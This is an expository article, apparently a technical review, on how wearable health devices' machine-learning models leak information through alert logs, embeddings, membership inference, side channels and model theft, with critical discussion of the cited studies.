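Most of those patterns will almost never occur. Suppose a wearer with a healthy heart gets a false alert in 1% of hours, and that each hour is independent. Then 0.99^24 ≈ 79% of this wearer's days contain no alert, and a day's log carries only about 1.9 bits on average. If another wearer has an irregular rhythm in 30% of hours, a day without an alert would come about once in 5,200 days, and the log would carry about 21 bits. Real episodes can last for several hours, which makes neighbouring entries similar and lowers the second figure, but the log would still reveal far more about this wearer than about the healthy one.

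The log can reveal at most this many bits about anything else, such as the wearer's sleep or daily routine. The actual amount depends on how closely the alerts follow those parts of the wearer's life. Nobody can calculate it from the number of patterns, and Paul and colleagues did not test heart alerts.

Alerts in real products often include more than a positive result. According to Google, the history of irregular rhythm notifications in the Google Health app shows the time of each irregular reading and the lowest and highest heart rate during it. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine explains in *FDA clears Fitbit feature to detect A-fib* that the algorithm assesses the pulse while the wearer is still or asleep. An irregular reading at 3 p.m. therefore suggests that the wearer was resting then, and an employer with access to the history could compare that time with the wearer's work schedule.

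A log that separated "no irregularity" from "no usable reading" would reveal even more. Each hour would have three possible values instead of two, so a day would have 3^24, or about 282 billion, possible patterns. Hours without a usable reading would tend to be those when the wearer was up and moving, so the log would roughly show when they slept and got up, even if their heartbeat was regular. For most wearers, who will rarely or never get a genuine alert, those hours might be the more revealing part of the log. A daily summary would hide the timing but be less useful to a doctor.

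An alert is much stronger evidence about the wearer's health than the absence of one. AASM cites a large study in which ECG patches confirmed 98% of the Fitbit algorithm's detections of atrial fibrillation. According to the entry for *Fitbit Irregular Rhythm Notifications* in AccessGUDID, a US government database of medical devices, the feature is not meant to report every episode. An insurer who obtained the alert history could be fairly confident that a customer with alerts had the condition, but could not conclude that a customer without alerts was free of it.

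### Rebuilding an ECG from its embedding

Instead of the recording, a wearable could send a server an embedding, the list of numbers a classifier computes from the waveform before it produces a label. Several models on the server could then use the embedding for different tests. An embedding is not a readable trace of the heartbeat, but it is large enough that it could still hold detailed information about the wearer. Ten numbers of eight bits each have 2^80 possible combinations, and embeddings usually contain many more than ten numbers. Experiments are needed to determine how much of this information an attacker can recover.

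To extract more information from motion embeddings, Paul and colleagues trained a model on several kinds of data together, so that the embedding of a movement sensor's signal became similar to the embedding of body positions taken from video. This training raised an attacker's accuracy in identifying the activity from 55.2% to 67.9%, even though the attacker saw only the movement data.

Most of that gain may not come from video, though. When the researchers deliberately paired movement data with the wrong body positions, accuracy still reached 65.0%. Correct pairing added only 2.9 percentage points, and the rest of the gain presumably came from the additional training. The researchers also tried and failed to use embeddings to recognise the same person in two different collections. The embeddings varied mainly by collection, because the devices, their positions on the body and the recording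 methods differed. Paul and colleagues warn that matching devices would make such recognition easier.

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Inversion from ECG Foundation Model*, showed that an attacker can reconstruct an ECG from its embedding. They studied foundation models, which developers train on large collections of recordings and then adapt to many tasks. A hospital or app might use one as a cloud service that takes in an ECG and returns an embedding. The attacker has obtained someone's embedding but has only black-box access to the model, with a limited number of queries.

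The attacker sends other ECGs to the model and uses the embeddings it returns to train a substitute model. The substitute can then produce many more artificial pairs of ECG and embedding without further queries to the original. The attacker uses these pairs to train another network to reconstruct an ECG from an embedding. Lee and colleagues tried this on four foundation models and tested it on a different collection of ECGs from the one they used for training. They compared the rebuilt and original signals by overall shape, by the time intervals within each heartbeat, and by whether disease classifiers still worked on the rebuilt signals.

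Their headline result is that rebuilt ECGs retained signs of heart disease "up to 99.6%". This percentage is a classifier's score on the rebuilt ECGs divided by its score on the originals, not the share of diagnoses the attack recovered. The score is the AUROC, a standard measure for classifiers. It is the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen person with a disease as more likely to have it than a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. If a classifier scored 0.900 on the original ECGs, retaining 99.6% would mean scoring about 0.896 on the rebuilt ones.

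This kind of ratio makes weak results look better than they are. In the same example, rebuilt ECGs that contained no information about disease would still score 0.5, which is 56% of 0.9. This hardly matters for the 99.6% figure because it is so close to 100%, but that figure is the best case, from one of the four models (ST-MEM) with 1,000 pairs obtained directly from the model.

Liu and colleagues trained their own model to rebuild waveforms, but the attacker in Lee and colleagues' study needs no help from the model's developers. A thousand queries is also a modest number for anyone who owns a device and can feed it signals. If a company promises that only embeddings leave the watch, it is sensible to assume that someone who obtained them could learn much about the wearer's heart health.

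Their experiment, however, used hospital ECG collections and models intended for cloud services, whereas a watch records a noisier signal and would probably need a much smaller model. A smaller embedding might lose more of the waveform, or it might keep exactly the features that matter for diagnosis, since its developers would train it to do so. Lee and colleagues also measured disease and waveform shape rather than identity, so it is still unknown whether a rebuilt ECG would match its owner's hospital record.

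## Can a model reveal whose data trained it?

Labels, alert logs and embeddings expose the wearer, and a model's outputs can also expose the people whose recordings trained it. In membership inference, an attacker who already has data about someone tries to work out whether the model's developers trained it on that person's data. *DeepLeak* (2026) writes the attack as a function, A(x, f, I) → {0, 1}, which takes a recording x, a model f and any background information I, and returns 1 for "member" of the training data or 0 for "non-member".

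The attacker learns only whether a person was in the training group and does not recover anyone's heartbeat from the model. How much harm this can do depends on who was in the group.

### Why training leaves a trace

Training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors on the training examples. Some of these adjustments capture patterns that many people share, such as the appearance of an irregular heart rhythm, but others fit the quirks of particular recordings, so models tend to be more accurate and more confident on their training examples than on new ones.

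Johansson, Olsson and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting*, measured this gap in hospital EEG recordings. They trained networks to predict the next 80 milliseconds of brain activity from the previous 400. The better network's total error was 13.9% of the signal's size for people in the training group and 22.3% for people outside it. The gap remained even though the researchers stopped training early to keep the networks from fitting quirks of the training data.

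A small gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new people does not guarantee privacy. The model can do well on new people on average and still have memorised a few unusual recordings, which in a heart dataset may well belong to people with rare conditions. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (Preen and Smith, 2026) found that, in tests on images and tables of data, the gap was a weak and inconsistent predictor of how many training records an attack could identify with very few false alarms.

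### When membership is health information

Medical researchers often recruit people by diagnosis. The public ECG collection CHFDB contains recordings from people with congestive heart failure, and SHAREE contains recordings from people with high blood pressure. If a developer trains a model only on CHFDB, anyone who establishes that a person's ECG was in the training data also learns that the person had heart failure.

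Yuan and Zhang (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Neural Network Pruning*, give the example of a model trained on confirmed cases of an infectious disease. In *CompLeak*, Li, Gao and colleagues describe an attacker who learns that someone took part in a confidential drug trial. Membership can also reveal where a person received care, according to *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025).

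But the attacker needs a recording of the target, which may already show the disease. Membership in the training data reveals more when the recording doesn't show the condition, as might happen if a psychiatric study had collected pulse data. Membership in a large, general group reveals much less. For the more than 100,000 people whose data trained Apple's hypertension feature, it would mostly show that they had joined a study.

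### How shadow models work

Suppose a model is 97% confident about someone's recording. The attacker cannot tell whether this is unusually high without knowing how confident the model would have been if it had never trained on that recording. Shadow models provide the comparison. They are imitations of the target model that the attacker trains, so the attacker knows exactly which data went into each one. Johansson and colleagues describe one version of the method:

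1. The attacker gathers recordings from people similar to those in the training group and draws many random subsets.
2. The attacker trains one shadow model on each subset, using the same design and training procedure as the target model.
3. The attacker runs recordings through each shadow model and labels each output "member" or "non-member", depending on whether that shadow model had trained on the recording.
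4. The attacker trains a classifier to tell the two kinds of output apart.
5. The attacker runs the target person's recording through the real model, and the classifier estimates the probability of membership from the output.

A stronger attack, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), tailors the comparison to one recording. The attacker trains some shadow models with the recording and some without it, then fits a bell curve to each group's errors on that recording. The score is the height of the "with" curve at the real model's error, divided by the height of the "without" curve at the same point.

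For example, suppose the shadow models' errors average 0.10 when trained with the recording and 0.20 when trained without it, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04. If the real model's error is 0.12, the heights of the two curves at that point are about 12.1 and 1.35. The error is therefore about nine times as likely if the person's recording was in the training data.

Johansson and colleagues trained 64 shadow models for each attack. Training 64 copies of an 18,500-parameter heartbeat classifier takes little computing power, so the resource demands that Preen and Smith call prohibitive in many settings are unlikely to protect a wearable's model. Finding similar recordings may be harder, although public ECG archives help.

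Most of these attacks use a model's scores. A watch may show only a label, which makes the attack harder but not impossible. Preen and Smith describe attacks that use only labels. These attacks rely on the fact that it tends to take more distortion to change a model's answer when the input is one of its training examples.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Researchers usually test an attack on equal numbers of members and non-members, so guessing is 50% accurate. Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, but an attacker who wants to act on a result needs to avoid mistaking non-members for members. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members that the attack labels as members, and the true-positive rate is the share of members that it correctly identifies. Many researchers now report the true-positive rate at a low, fixed false-positive rate, such as 1% or 0.1%. This measures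 how many members an attack can identify with confidence, as *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) explains.

An attack can be accurate overall and still find few training-set members at a low false-positive rate. *Revisiting Privacy Risks in Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (Fu, Li and Wang, 2026) tested eight attacks on an image classifier. One was 85.2% accurate but found only 0.74% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, less than the 1% that random guessing would find. Another was 87.1% accurate and found 51.8% of members at the same false-positive rate.

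An attack that flags 95% of members and wrongly flags 25% of non-members is 85% accurate, because (95 + 75) ÷ 2 = 85. An attack that flags 10% of members and 1% of non-members is only (10 + 99) ÷ 2 = 54.5% accurate, but its positive results are much stronger evidence that a person's data was used in training.

### What a positive result is worth

The strength of that evidence depends on what the attacker already believed. A true-positive rate of 10% at a false-positive rate of 1% is a realistic example, since Fu and colleagues' best black-box attack on a model trained on Texas hospital discharge records reached 10.84% at the same false-positive rate.

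Suppose the attacker tests 10,000 people, of whom 1% were in the training data:

- members flagged: 100 × 0.10 = 10
- non-members flagged: 9,900 × 0.01 = 99
- chance that a flagged person was a member: 10 ÷ 109 ≈ 9%

If half of the 10,000 people were members, the same attack would be far more convincing:

- members flagged: 5,000 × 0.10 = 500
- non-members flagged: 5,000 × 0.01 = 50
- chance that a flagged person was a member: 500 ÷ 550 ≈ 91%

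In both cases, a positive result multiplies the odds of membership by 10, the ratio of the two rates. As with identifying someone by their pulse, outside knowledge helps a lot. If an employer knows that an employee attended a clinic, and that the clinic enrolled about half of its patients in a study, a positive result could make the employer fairly sure that the employee was in the study.

A negative result says little because the attack misses 90% of members. It would lower the employer's estimate only from 50% to about 48%.

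### The audit of ECG encoders

The most direct evidence on heart signals comes from *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (2026), in which Wang, Khatibi and colleagues tested encoders, models that turn a stretch of ECG into an embedding for other software to use. Wang and Khatibi also led the earlier study that put names to anonymous ECGs.

They tested four designs. SimCLR-CNN and TS2Vec are contrastive encoders, which learn to give similar embeddings to two altered copies of the same stretch of ECG and different embeddings to different stretches. MAE-CNN and MAE-Transformer are masked autoencoders, which learn by reconstructing the half of each stretch that the training procedure hides. The researchers trained each design separately on five public ECG collections and tried three kinds of access:

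- **Scores.** The attacker sees one number for each ten-second window. For a masked autoencoder, this is the reconstruction error. For a contrastive encoder, it measures how similar the embeddings of two altered copies are.
- **Summary statistics.** The attacker calculates the average, spread, maximum and 90th percentile of a person's scores, then trains a small network on people whose membership is already known.
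- **Embeddings.** The attacker averages a person's embeddings and measures how close the result is to the five nearest known members.

The first kind of access is the most relevant to wearables. Nagarajan and Polachan's arrhythmia detector also computes a reconstruction error before it gives a label, so a product that stored or sent this error would expose a similar score.

Windows from the same person are very similar, so the researchers used the attacks to infer whether each person, rather than each window, was in the training data. They used up to 2,000 windows per person and, for the score attack, averaged each person's 50 highest scores. They set each threshold on one group of people, aiming for a false-positive rate of 1%, and tested it on another group.

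The table gives the share of members identified, from the least to the most exposed of the four encoders. The paper's main text gives the number of windows rather than people, so most of the sizes are estimates. A day-long recording produces about 17,280 windows, one every five seconds.

| Collection | Approximate size | Scores | Summary statistics | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTDB (long-term recordings) | 6–7 recordings | 0–33% | 0–50% | 0–67% |
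| CHFDB (heart failure) | 12–15 recordings | 0–63% | 33–38% | 14–100% |
| BUTQDB (recordings from daily life) | 20 recordings | 14–80% | 20–83% | 29–100% |
| MIT-BIH (arrhythmia) | 47 people | 0–32% | 20–30% | 13–35% |
| SHAREE (high blood pressure) | 130 recordings | 0–14% | 12–25% | 6–28% |

With embeddings from either contrastive encoder, the attack identified every member tested in CHFDB and BUTQDB. In SHAREE, the largest collection, no attack identified more than 27.5% of members. Withholding embeddings would not solve the problem, because an attack using only scores identified 80% of BUTQDB members with SimCLR-CNN and 67% with MAE-CNN, more than the 57% identified from MAE-CNN's embeddings.

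The audit's main weakness is that all the non-members came from other collections. The attacks may therefore have partly recognised the equipment or processing rather than the person. BUTQDB's device took 1,000 measurements a second and SHAREE's took 128, and converting both to 250 may have left traces that an encoder can detect.

This objection applies especially to the embedding attack. Recordings from one collection would probably have similar embeddings even in an encoder that was never trained on them. Running the attack on such an encoder would show how much of the result comes from training, but the paper reports no such test.

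Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and argue that identifying the hospital or study behind a recording is itself a privacy risk. It is, but if the recording alone reveals its source, the trained model isn't leaking it.

The highest figures are also imprecise because the collections are small. The researchers had to divide each collection between training the attack, setting its threshold and testing it, so "every member" may mean only a handful of people. A false-positive rate of 1% cannot be measured with so few non-members, since one false alarm among ten people is already 10%. Collection size cannot fully explain the leakage, because LTDB is the smallest collection and leaked less than BUTQDB.

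### A cleaner test on brain signals

Johansson and colleagues avoided the problem of mixed collections by taking members and non-members from the same hospital's EEG archive. In each of five runs, they trained a network on 20 people and tested the attacks on those 20 and 20 others. The attacker had black-box access but knew the network's design and training procedure.

The attacks used either a single window of signal or all of a person's windows to infer whether that person's data had trained the model. With all the windows, several versions of the attack identified every member of the training set without a false alarm. Each run included only 20 non-members, however, so the true false-positive rate could still be a few per cent.

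Combining windows helps because weak evidence accumulates. If each window raised the odds of membership by 1%, 1,000 independent windows would multiply the odds by 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. Overlapping windows are not independent, so the real gain is smaller, but each person in this study had 14,881 of them.

This is stronger evidence of leakage than the ECG audit, but for these results the attacker had an unusual advantage: the entire recording used in training. Someone with a recording from another day would probably do worse, and how much worse is a key question for wearables. The training groups were also very small, and Johansson and colleagues found that larger groups leaked less.

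Some wearable models are trained on small groups. *Pulse-PPG* (Saha, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained a general-purpose pulse model on data from 120 people in a 100-day study. The data consisted of 822,247 four-minute segments, or about 6,900 per person. The group is closer in size to SHAREE's than to Apple's, and each person contributed far more data than a typical hospital patient would. The researchers planned to publish the model's parameters but did not test it for membership inference.

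### Does shrinking the model hide its training data?

Wearable models usually store their parameters in eight bits. Experiments suggest that rounding to eight bits does almost nothing to hide the traces of individual training records, though the experiments used images, text and tables rather than biosignals.

Fu and colleagues tested six quantisation methods. Eight-bit models were about as vulnerable as the originals, and four-bit models were usually only slightly less so. On the Texas hospital records, the best black-box attack's true-positive rate fell from 10.84% to between 8.54% and 10.42%, depending on the quantisation method.

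MobileNetV2, a compact image network, seems to be only a partial exception. Four-bit quantisation cut the same attack's accuracy from 77.8% to as little as 53.4%, close to guessing. But at a 1% false-positive rate, the attack still identified 4 to 7% of members, compared with 7.84% before quantisation. Quantisation made most members harder to identify but gave the most exposed ones much less protection.

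Fu and colleagues found that two-bit models leaked far less, but most became nearly useless. *Bits for Privacy* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reported better results for image classifiers whose parameters could take only three values. With one method, the share of training examples identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1% fell from 37.65% to 0.31%, while the classifier's accuracy fell from 70.2% to 62.4%. The results may differ because Zhang and colleagues rounded only the parameters, whereas Fu and colleagues also rounded the values passing between layers.

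A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is safe, since a stronger attack may succeed. *An Indicator of Membership Inference Security in Post-Training Quantized Models* (Aubinais, Formont and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a theoretical indicator of how well a quantised model would resist the most powerful possible attack.

Studies of pruning, which removes a model's least important parameters, disagree more. *Against Membership Inference Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reported that its pruning method lowered attack accuracy by up to 13.6%. Yuan and Zhang tested 255 pruned models and found that most pruning methods increased leakage when the pruned model was about as accurate as the original. *Defending Against Membership Inference Attacks on Iteratively Pruned Deep Neural Networks* (Shang, Wang and colleagues) also found more memorisation in models pruned in repeated rounds.

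Retraining probably explains much of the disagreement. Developers often retrain a pruned model on the original data to recover lost accuracy, and the model can memorise more of that data in the process. *GECKO* (2020), a study of models for embedded devices, measured the effects of pruning and retraining separately. Aggressive pruning reduced both leakage and accuracy, and retraining then raised leakage above its original level.

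Compression can also create a new risk if an attacker has access to more than one version of a model. It changes a model's outputs differently for data the model was trained on than for other data, so comparing two versions' outputs can reveal more than either does alone. When Li and colleagues tried to tell whether images had been used to train a classifier, they were right 56.7% of the time using the full model, 52.9% using a copy with 90% of its parameters removed, and 79.9% using both. A manufacturer that offers a full model in the cloud and a compressed one on the watch could give attackers the same opportunity.

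## What does the hardware give away while the model runs?

Membership inference normally uses a model's output, such as a score, a label or an embedding. A manufacturer could withhold all of these, but the chip would still compute them, and its power use and radio emissions depend on the values it is processing. Engineers call these unintended signals side channels, and a recording of one over time a trace.

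A trace can reveal information about the model's input (on a wearable, a body signal), its output (such as a rhythm label), and whether the input was in the training data. An attacker can capture a wearer's input or output only while the device is processing that person's signals. To test whether an input was in the training data, however, the attacker can use a unit bought in a shop, because every unit of a product usually contains the same model.

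### Why computation leaks

A chip stores numbers as bits and draws extra current when bits change. Changing a stored 0 (00000000) to 1 (00000001) changes one bit, while changing it to 127 (01111111) changes seven and draws slightly more current. A neural network does thousands of multiplications for each result, so two different heartbeats produce different patterns of bit changes. *HAWC-Leak* (2026), which measured several kinds of computation on a reprogrammable chip, attributes a neural network's power use mainly to these data-dependent bit changes.

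In *Leaky Nets*, Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan (2021) measured changes in a microcontroller's current by putting a 10-ohm resistor in its supply line and recording the voltage across the resistor 250 million times a second. Each extra milliampere adds 0.01 volts. An attacker who cannot cut into the supply line can hold a small antenna near the chip instead, because changing currents produce changing magnetic fields.

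One of the chips Maji and colleagues tested was the ATmega328P, the Arduino Uno processor that Zambrano-de la Torre and colleagues used to classify heartbeats. Many neural networks include a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. In a network using floating-point numbers, this step took longer for negative values than for positive ones, so its timing revealed the sign of a hidden value. Maji and colleagues recovered inputs from such networks and from ones with simpler number formats, and also recovered model parameters. They describe a fitness tracker that classifies ECGs as a possible target, but they used images in their tests and kept the chip's communication interfaces and other peripherals inactive while the network ran.

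Most of the newer attacks use profiling. The attacker first records many traces from a device they control, using known inputs, and trains a model to link traces to secrets. They then apply that model to a trace from the target device.

### Recovering the input or the output

The sensitive part of a medical record may simply be whether the patient has a certain disease, as Liu, van Hoek and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions Through Physical Side Channel*. Their attack, ScaAR, therefore uses radio emissions to predict the category of an input without rebuilding the input itself.

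The researchers tested ScaAR on image classifiers running on the AMD ZCU104, a development board with a reprogrammable chip, and on a Raspberry Pi 3, a small single-board computer. The images fell into ten categories, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. From a single trace per image, ScaAR identified the correct category 45.6 to 92.8% of the time on the ZCU104, depending on the network and the images, and 96.3% of the time in the one combination reported for the Raspberry Pi. On the ZCU104, it predicted the network's output correctly 41.0 to 93.7% of the time.

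The Raspberry Pi result is strange because the network itself classified only 72.4% of those images correctly. An attack can in principle be more accurate than the network it observes, since a trace reflects the network's internal values as well as its final output. But the categories may also have differed in something unrelated to the network's calculations, such as the chip's temperature if images of one category were run together. The ZCU104 results are easier to believe, partly because ScaAR failed there when the researchers replaced the trained network with an untrained one.

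ScaAR's accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 80.0% when the researchers took down their equipment and set it up again. Changing the hardware design reduced accuracy much more. In *Exploring Semantic Leakage in Edge FPGA Implementations of Neural Networks*, a follow-up on the same type of board, Liu, Miteloudi and colleagues (2026) identified the image category 26.6 to 50.2% of the time when they trained and tested the attack on the same circuit layout. When they tested it on a different layout of the same network, accuracy was mostly around 10%, no better than guessing. An attacker may therefore need to match the way a product runs its model as well as its type of chip, and a software update could force them to start again.

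Liu, van Hoek and colleagues describe a threat in which someone hides an antenna near a locked phone. In their experiments, however, they placed a near-field probe at a capacitor on a bare circuit board, after searching for the spot with the clearest signal, and they don't report the distance. They also slowed the Raspberry Pi to 600 megahertz to suit their oscilloscope, used one of the Pi's pins to mark when to record, and ran only one inference task at a time.

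In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues reconstructed whole images from the radio emissions of Google's Coral Edge TPU, a low-power chip for running neural networks. They combined profiling with a generative network that produces an image from a trace. Their abstract reports success with several network designs but gives neither a success rate nor the probe's distance from the chip. Separate measurements on the same product family suggest the probe has to be very close. In *No TPU Left Behind* (2025), the researchers used a motorised table to position a probe over the chip package, and a pin on the board signalled when each inference ended.

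A generative network can also produce a convincing image from weak evidence, because it has learned what such images usually look like. One trained on ECGs might produce a plausible heartbeat that isn't the wearer's. Liu, van Hoek and colleagues had trouble reproducing an earlier generative attack on anything more complicated than handwritten digits.

*Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes recovering both generated text and users' prompts from the radio emissions of a Raspberry Pi 5 running a language model with about a billion parameters. This attack matters more for a health assistant on a phone or home hub than for a heartbeat classifier, which is thousands of times smaller than such a language model.

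*Side-channel attacks and countermeasures for heart rate retrieval from ECG characterization device* (Desai, Rodríguez González and colleagues, 2025) showed that the power use of an ECG-processing device can reveal heart rate, and that randomly varying the supply voltage can hide it. The device uses signal processing, describing heartbeats with a set of mathematical curves, rather than a trained classifier. Even so, if a wearable does a burst of work for every beat, heart rate could be the easiest thing to read from its power use. A power trace that showed the exact timing of those bursts would reveal the intervals between heartbeats, which are all that Akbari and colleagues' detector needs to recognise atrial fibrillation.

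### Inferring membership from power use

Sanjaya and Mishra (2026), in *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning*, tested whether power use alone can reveal who or what was in the training data. Their attacker has the device and can choose its input and measure its power use. The attacker also knows the network's architecture and the input's correct category, and has data similar to the training data, but cannot see any of the model's outputs, including the predicted label.

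The attack adapts the shadow-model method to physical measurements:

1. The attacker trains four shadow models and runs them on a second device with the same hardware as the target.
2. The attacker records power traces for 16,000 inputs, half of them members of a shadow model's training data and half non-members. Each trace is the average of five measurements.
3. The attacker finds the part of the computation where the two groups' traces differ most.
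4. The attacker trains a classifier for each image category to tell members' traces from non-members'.
5. The attacker runs the input in question on the target device, and the classifier predicts membership from the trace.

The power traces differed most near the end of the computation, when the chip compares the scores for the ten categories and picks the highest. On one chip, the researchers needed only the last 20,000 measurements, or about 0.19 milliseconds at 105 million measurements a second. They also used the traces to predict which category the model had chosen. For one model, they were right 62.2% of the time, compared with 11.1% for always guessing the most common category. Someone measuring the power could therefore often infer the category even if the screen didn't show it.

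The two microcontrollers are close to what a simple wearable might contain. The STM32F3 runs at 72 megahertz with 40 kilobytes of working memory, and the XMEGA runs at 32 megahertz with 8 kilobytes. The simpler of the two network designs has about 43,000 eight-bit weights, similar in size to some heartbeat classifiers. The inputs, however, were small images from four standard collections: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST) and two sets of photographs (CIFAR10 and CINIC10).

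Sanjaya and Mishra mainly report the area under the curve (AUC, also called AUROC), which here measures how reliably the attack ranks members above non-members. Their highest AUC was 0.907. In 11 of 16 combinations of network, image collection and chip, their power attack had a higher AUC than an attack based on the model's labels rather than its power use.

The table shows the results for the simpler network on the STM32F3. The last column gives the share of members that the power attack identified at a false-positive rate of 1%.

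| Images | Model's accuracy on training images | Model's accuracy on new images | AUC, power attack | AUC, label-only attack | Members identified from power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 92.2% | 0.62 | 0.53 | 1.4% |
| FashionMNIST | 99.9% | 83.2% | 0.68 | 0.60 | 3.7% |
| CIFAR10 | 85.3% | 25.5% | 0.80 | 0.81 | 6.8% |
| CINIC10 | 93.9% | 19.0% | 0.91 | 0.90 | 19.7% |

The power attack's best result came from a badly overfit model, which correctly classified 93.9% of its training images but only 19.0% of new ones. An attacker who simply guessed that an image was in the training set whenever the model classified it correctly would be right (93.9 + 81.0) ÷ 2 ≈ 87.5% of the time, compared with 83.1% for the power attack. When the researchers used only images that the model had classified correctly, the power attack's AUC fell from 0.907 to 0.685.

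No manufacturer would sell a heart monitor that was wrong about four out of five new people, so a commercial model should behave more like the MNIST model than the CINIC10 one. For the MNIST model, a positive result from the power attack would raise an employer's estimate that someone was in the training data from 50% to only 58%, compared with 95% for the CINIC10 model. More training data also weakened the attack. Its AUC on the STM32F3 fell from 0.79 to 0.57 as the MNIST training set grew from 200 to 5,000 images.

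The power attack's advantage over label-only attacks also depends on the measure. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the power attack identified more members in only 3 of the 16 combinations. Still, an attacker who sees no output can come close to one who sees the label.

Body signals could make the attack stronger in one respect, because an attacker could combine power traces from many stretches of one person's signal, much as Johansson and colleagues combined EEG windows. Sanjaya and Mishra judged each image separately.

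### From the laboratory to the wrist

To test a particular person's ECG on a real wearable, an attacker has to get it into the model. Sanjaya and Mishra sent their images directly to the chip, but a wearable takes its input from sensors. The attacker would have to play the recording into the electrodes as a voltage, imitate a pulse with flickering light, or change the device's software. Playing a signal through a sensor adds noise, so the model would receive a slightly different input each time, and averaging repeated measurements would work less well.

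The type of chip also affects how hard a device is to measure. *Breaking ECDSA with Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks* (2025) explains that modern phone chips are harder to measure because they have several processor cores, change clock speed as they work, and use very small transistors. High-end smartwatches probably share some of these difficulties. A patch or ring with a simple microcontroller is more like the laboratory boards, so cheaper, simpler wearables may be more exposed.

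An attacker who obtains a lost, resold, repaired or seized device has plenty of time with the hardware. But the owner is no longer wearing it, so their heartbeats pass through the model only if the device has stored old recordings and processes them again. This access is therefore more useful for copying the model or testing whether someone's data was used to train it than for reading the owner's signals. An attacker who returns the device is a greater threat to the wearer, because they could leave measuring equipment inside it. Maji and colleagues mention hidden low-power circuits as one way to collect traces while a fitness tracker is in normal use.

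Some attacks need no probe. Sanjaya and Mishra describe an earlier membership attack in which an ordinary app read energy measurements through Android's standard interfaces. That attack targeted models that do less work on some inputs than on others, which makes their energy use more revealing. It also relied on specially made examples that the attacker had planted in the training data. A small heartbeat classifier usually runs the same steps for every beat, so its total energy use should vary much less. However, a manufacturer that adds shortcuts to save battery could make this kind of attack easier.

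In *MagWatch*, the closest test on commercial wearables, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recorded magnetic signals from two Apple watches, a Xiaomi and a Huawei to work out which of 16 apps someone had opened. They were right about 90% of the time at close range. Accuracy dropped sharply beyond 7.5 centimetres and was below 20% at 12.5 centimetres, compared with about 6% for guessing. WPI's *The Privacy Risk on Your Wrist* (2026), a statement from the university where some of the researchers work, says the system was accurate within about 5 inches (12.7 centimetres), which overstates the range given those figures.

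The researchers tested only watches connected to a mobile network, which emit stronger signals than Bluetooth-only ones. The watches lay still with all background apps closed. The attack was 93% accurate when apps started from scratch but only 16% accurate when an app was already partly loaded, as a health monitor that runs all day might be.

MagWatch can reveal that someone opened a heart-rate app, although it sometimes confused that app with a fitness app using the same sensor. It did not recover a heart rate or anything a model had computed. Its sensor took one reading every 10 milliseconds. The emotion classifier in *Synheart Emotion* takes 4.5 milliseconds to run on an Apple Watch Ultra 2, one of the watches tested, so a whole inference could fall between two readings.

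### What would count as a demonstration?

A convincing demonstration of an attack would use an unmodified commercial device on a person moving normally, with the case closed and the radio and screen working as usual. The attacker would train on a different unit of the same product and on different people, then recover a body signal or a health label from a stated distance. The researchers would also need to show that the attack did better than always guessing the most common result, since "normal rhythm" would be right for most people.

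An attacker could run a membership attack in a laboratory, because they can buy the product. For the result to be convincing, the model would have to work well on new people, and the members and non-members would have to come from the same study, unlike those in the audit of ECG encoders.

No published study appears to meet either standard. In *A Case Study Exploring Side-Channel Attacks On Pet Wearables*, Levina, Varyukhin and colleagues attacked a real wearable product, a discontinued dog activity tracker, through its radio emissions. But they obtained data while the tracker was encoding it, not while it was running a model.

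A useful first step would be to measure the power use of Zambrano-de la Torre and colleagues' heartbeat classifier. This would take fairly little work, because the classifier's training data is public and Maji and colleagues have already measured the chip it runs on. The results would show whether a quantised network leaks rhythm labels as readily as image labels, but not how much of that signal gets through a watch case on a moving wrist.

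## How can a model be stolen from a wearable?

A thief who wants a wearable's model can simply buy the product. There are three main ways to steal the model:

| Route | What the thief needs | What the thief gets |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the stored model | The app, the firmware file or access to the device's memory | An exact copy |
| Training a surrogate on the model's answers | A working device, a way to feed it inputs and many realistic recordings | An imitation |
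| Inferring parameters from side channels | Physical access, measuring equipment and usually the network's architecture | Anything from one exact parameter to a working approximation of the whole model |

Researchers judge an imitation by its accuracy (how often it is right) and its fidelity (how often it gives the same answer as the original, mistakes included). A competitor who wants to sell a similar product mainly needs accuracy, while fidelity matters more to someone who wants to study the original, for example to learn about the people whose data trained it.

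### Copying the stored model

An app stores its model in its installation package, and a microcontroller stores one in its firmware. If the maker has not encrypted the model, a thief only has to find and read it.

Most of the evidence comes from phone apps. Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) collected about 210,000 Android app packages dating from 2020 onwards for *SoK*, a survey that also tested published attacks. These packages contained 16,500 models, about 3,000 of them distinct. The researchers could read 48.8% of all the models and 33.8% of the distinct ones without breaking any protection. The first figure is higher because unprotected models were more likely to appear in several apps.

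Encryption takes little time. On a Pixel 6 phone, Nayan and colleagues decrypted a one-megabyte file in 0.02 seconds. They suspect that many developers leave models unprotected because the available tools work only with particular vendors or machine-learning frameworks.

Encrypting a model may not prevent its theft. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites an earlier study in which 41% of machine-learning apps did not protect their models, and models could still be extracted from 66% of those that did. An ordinary processor needs readable parameters to run a model, so a decrypted copy usually sits in memory while the app is working. Some developers have also shipped the decryption key inside the app.

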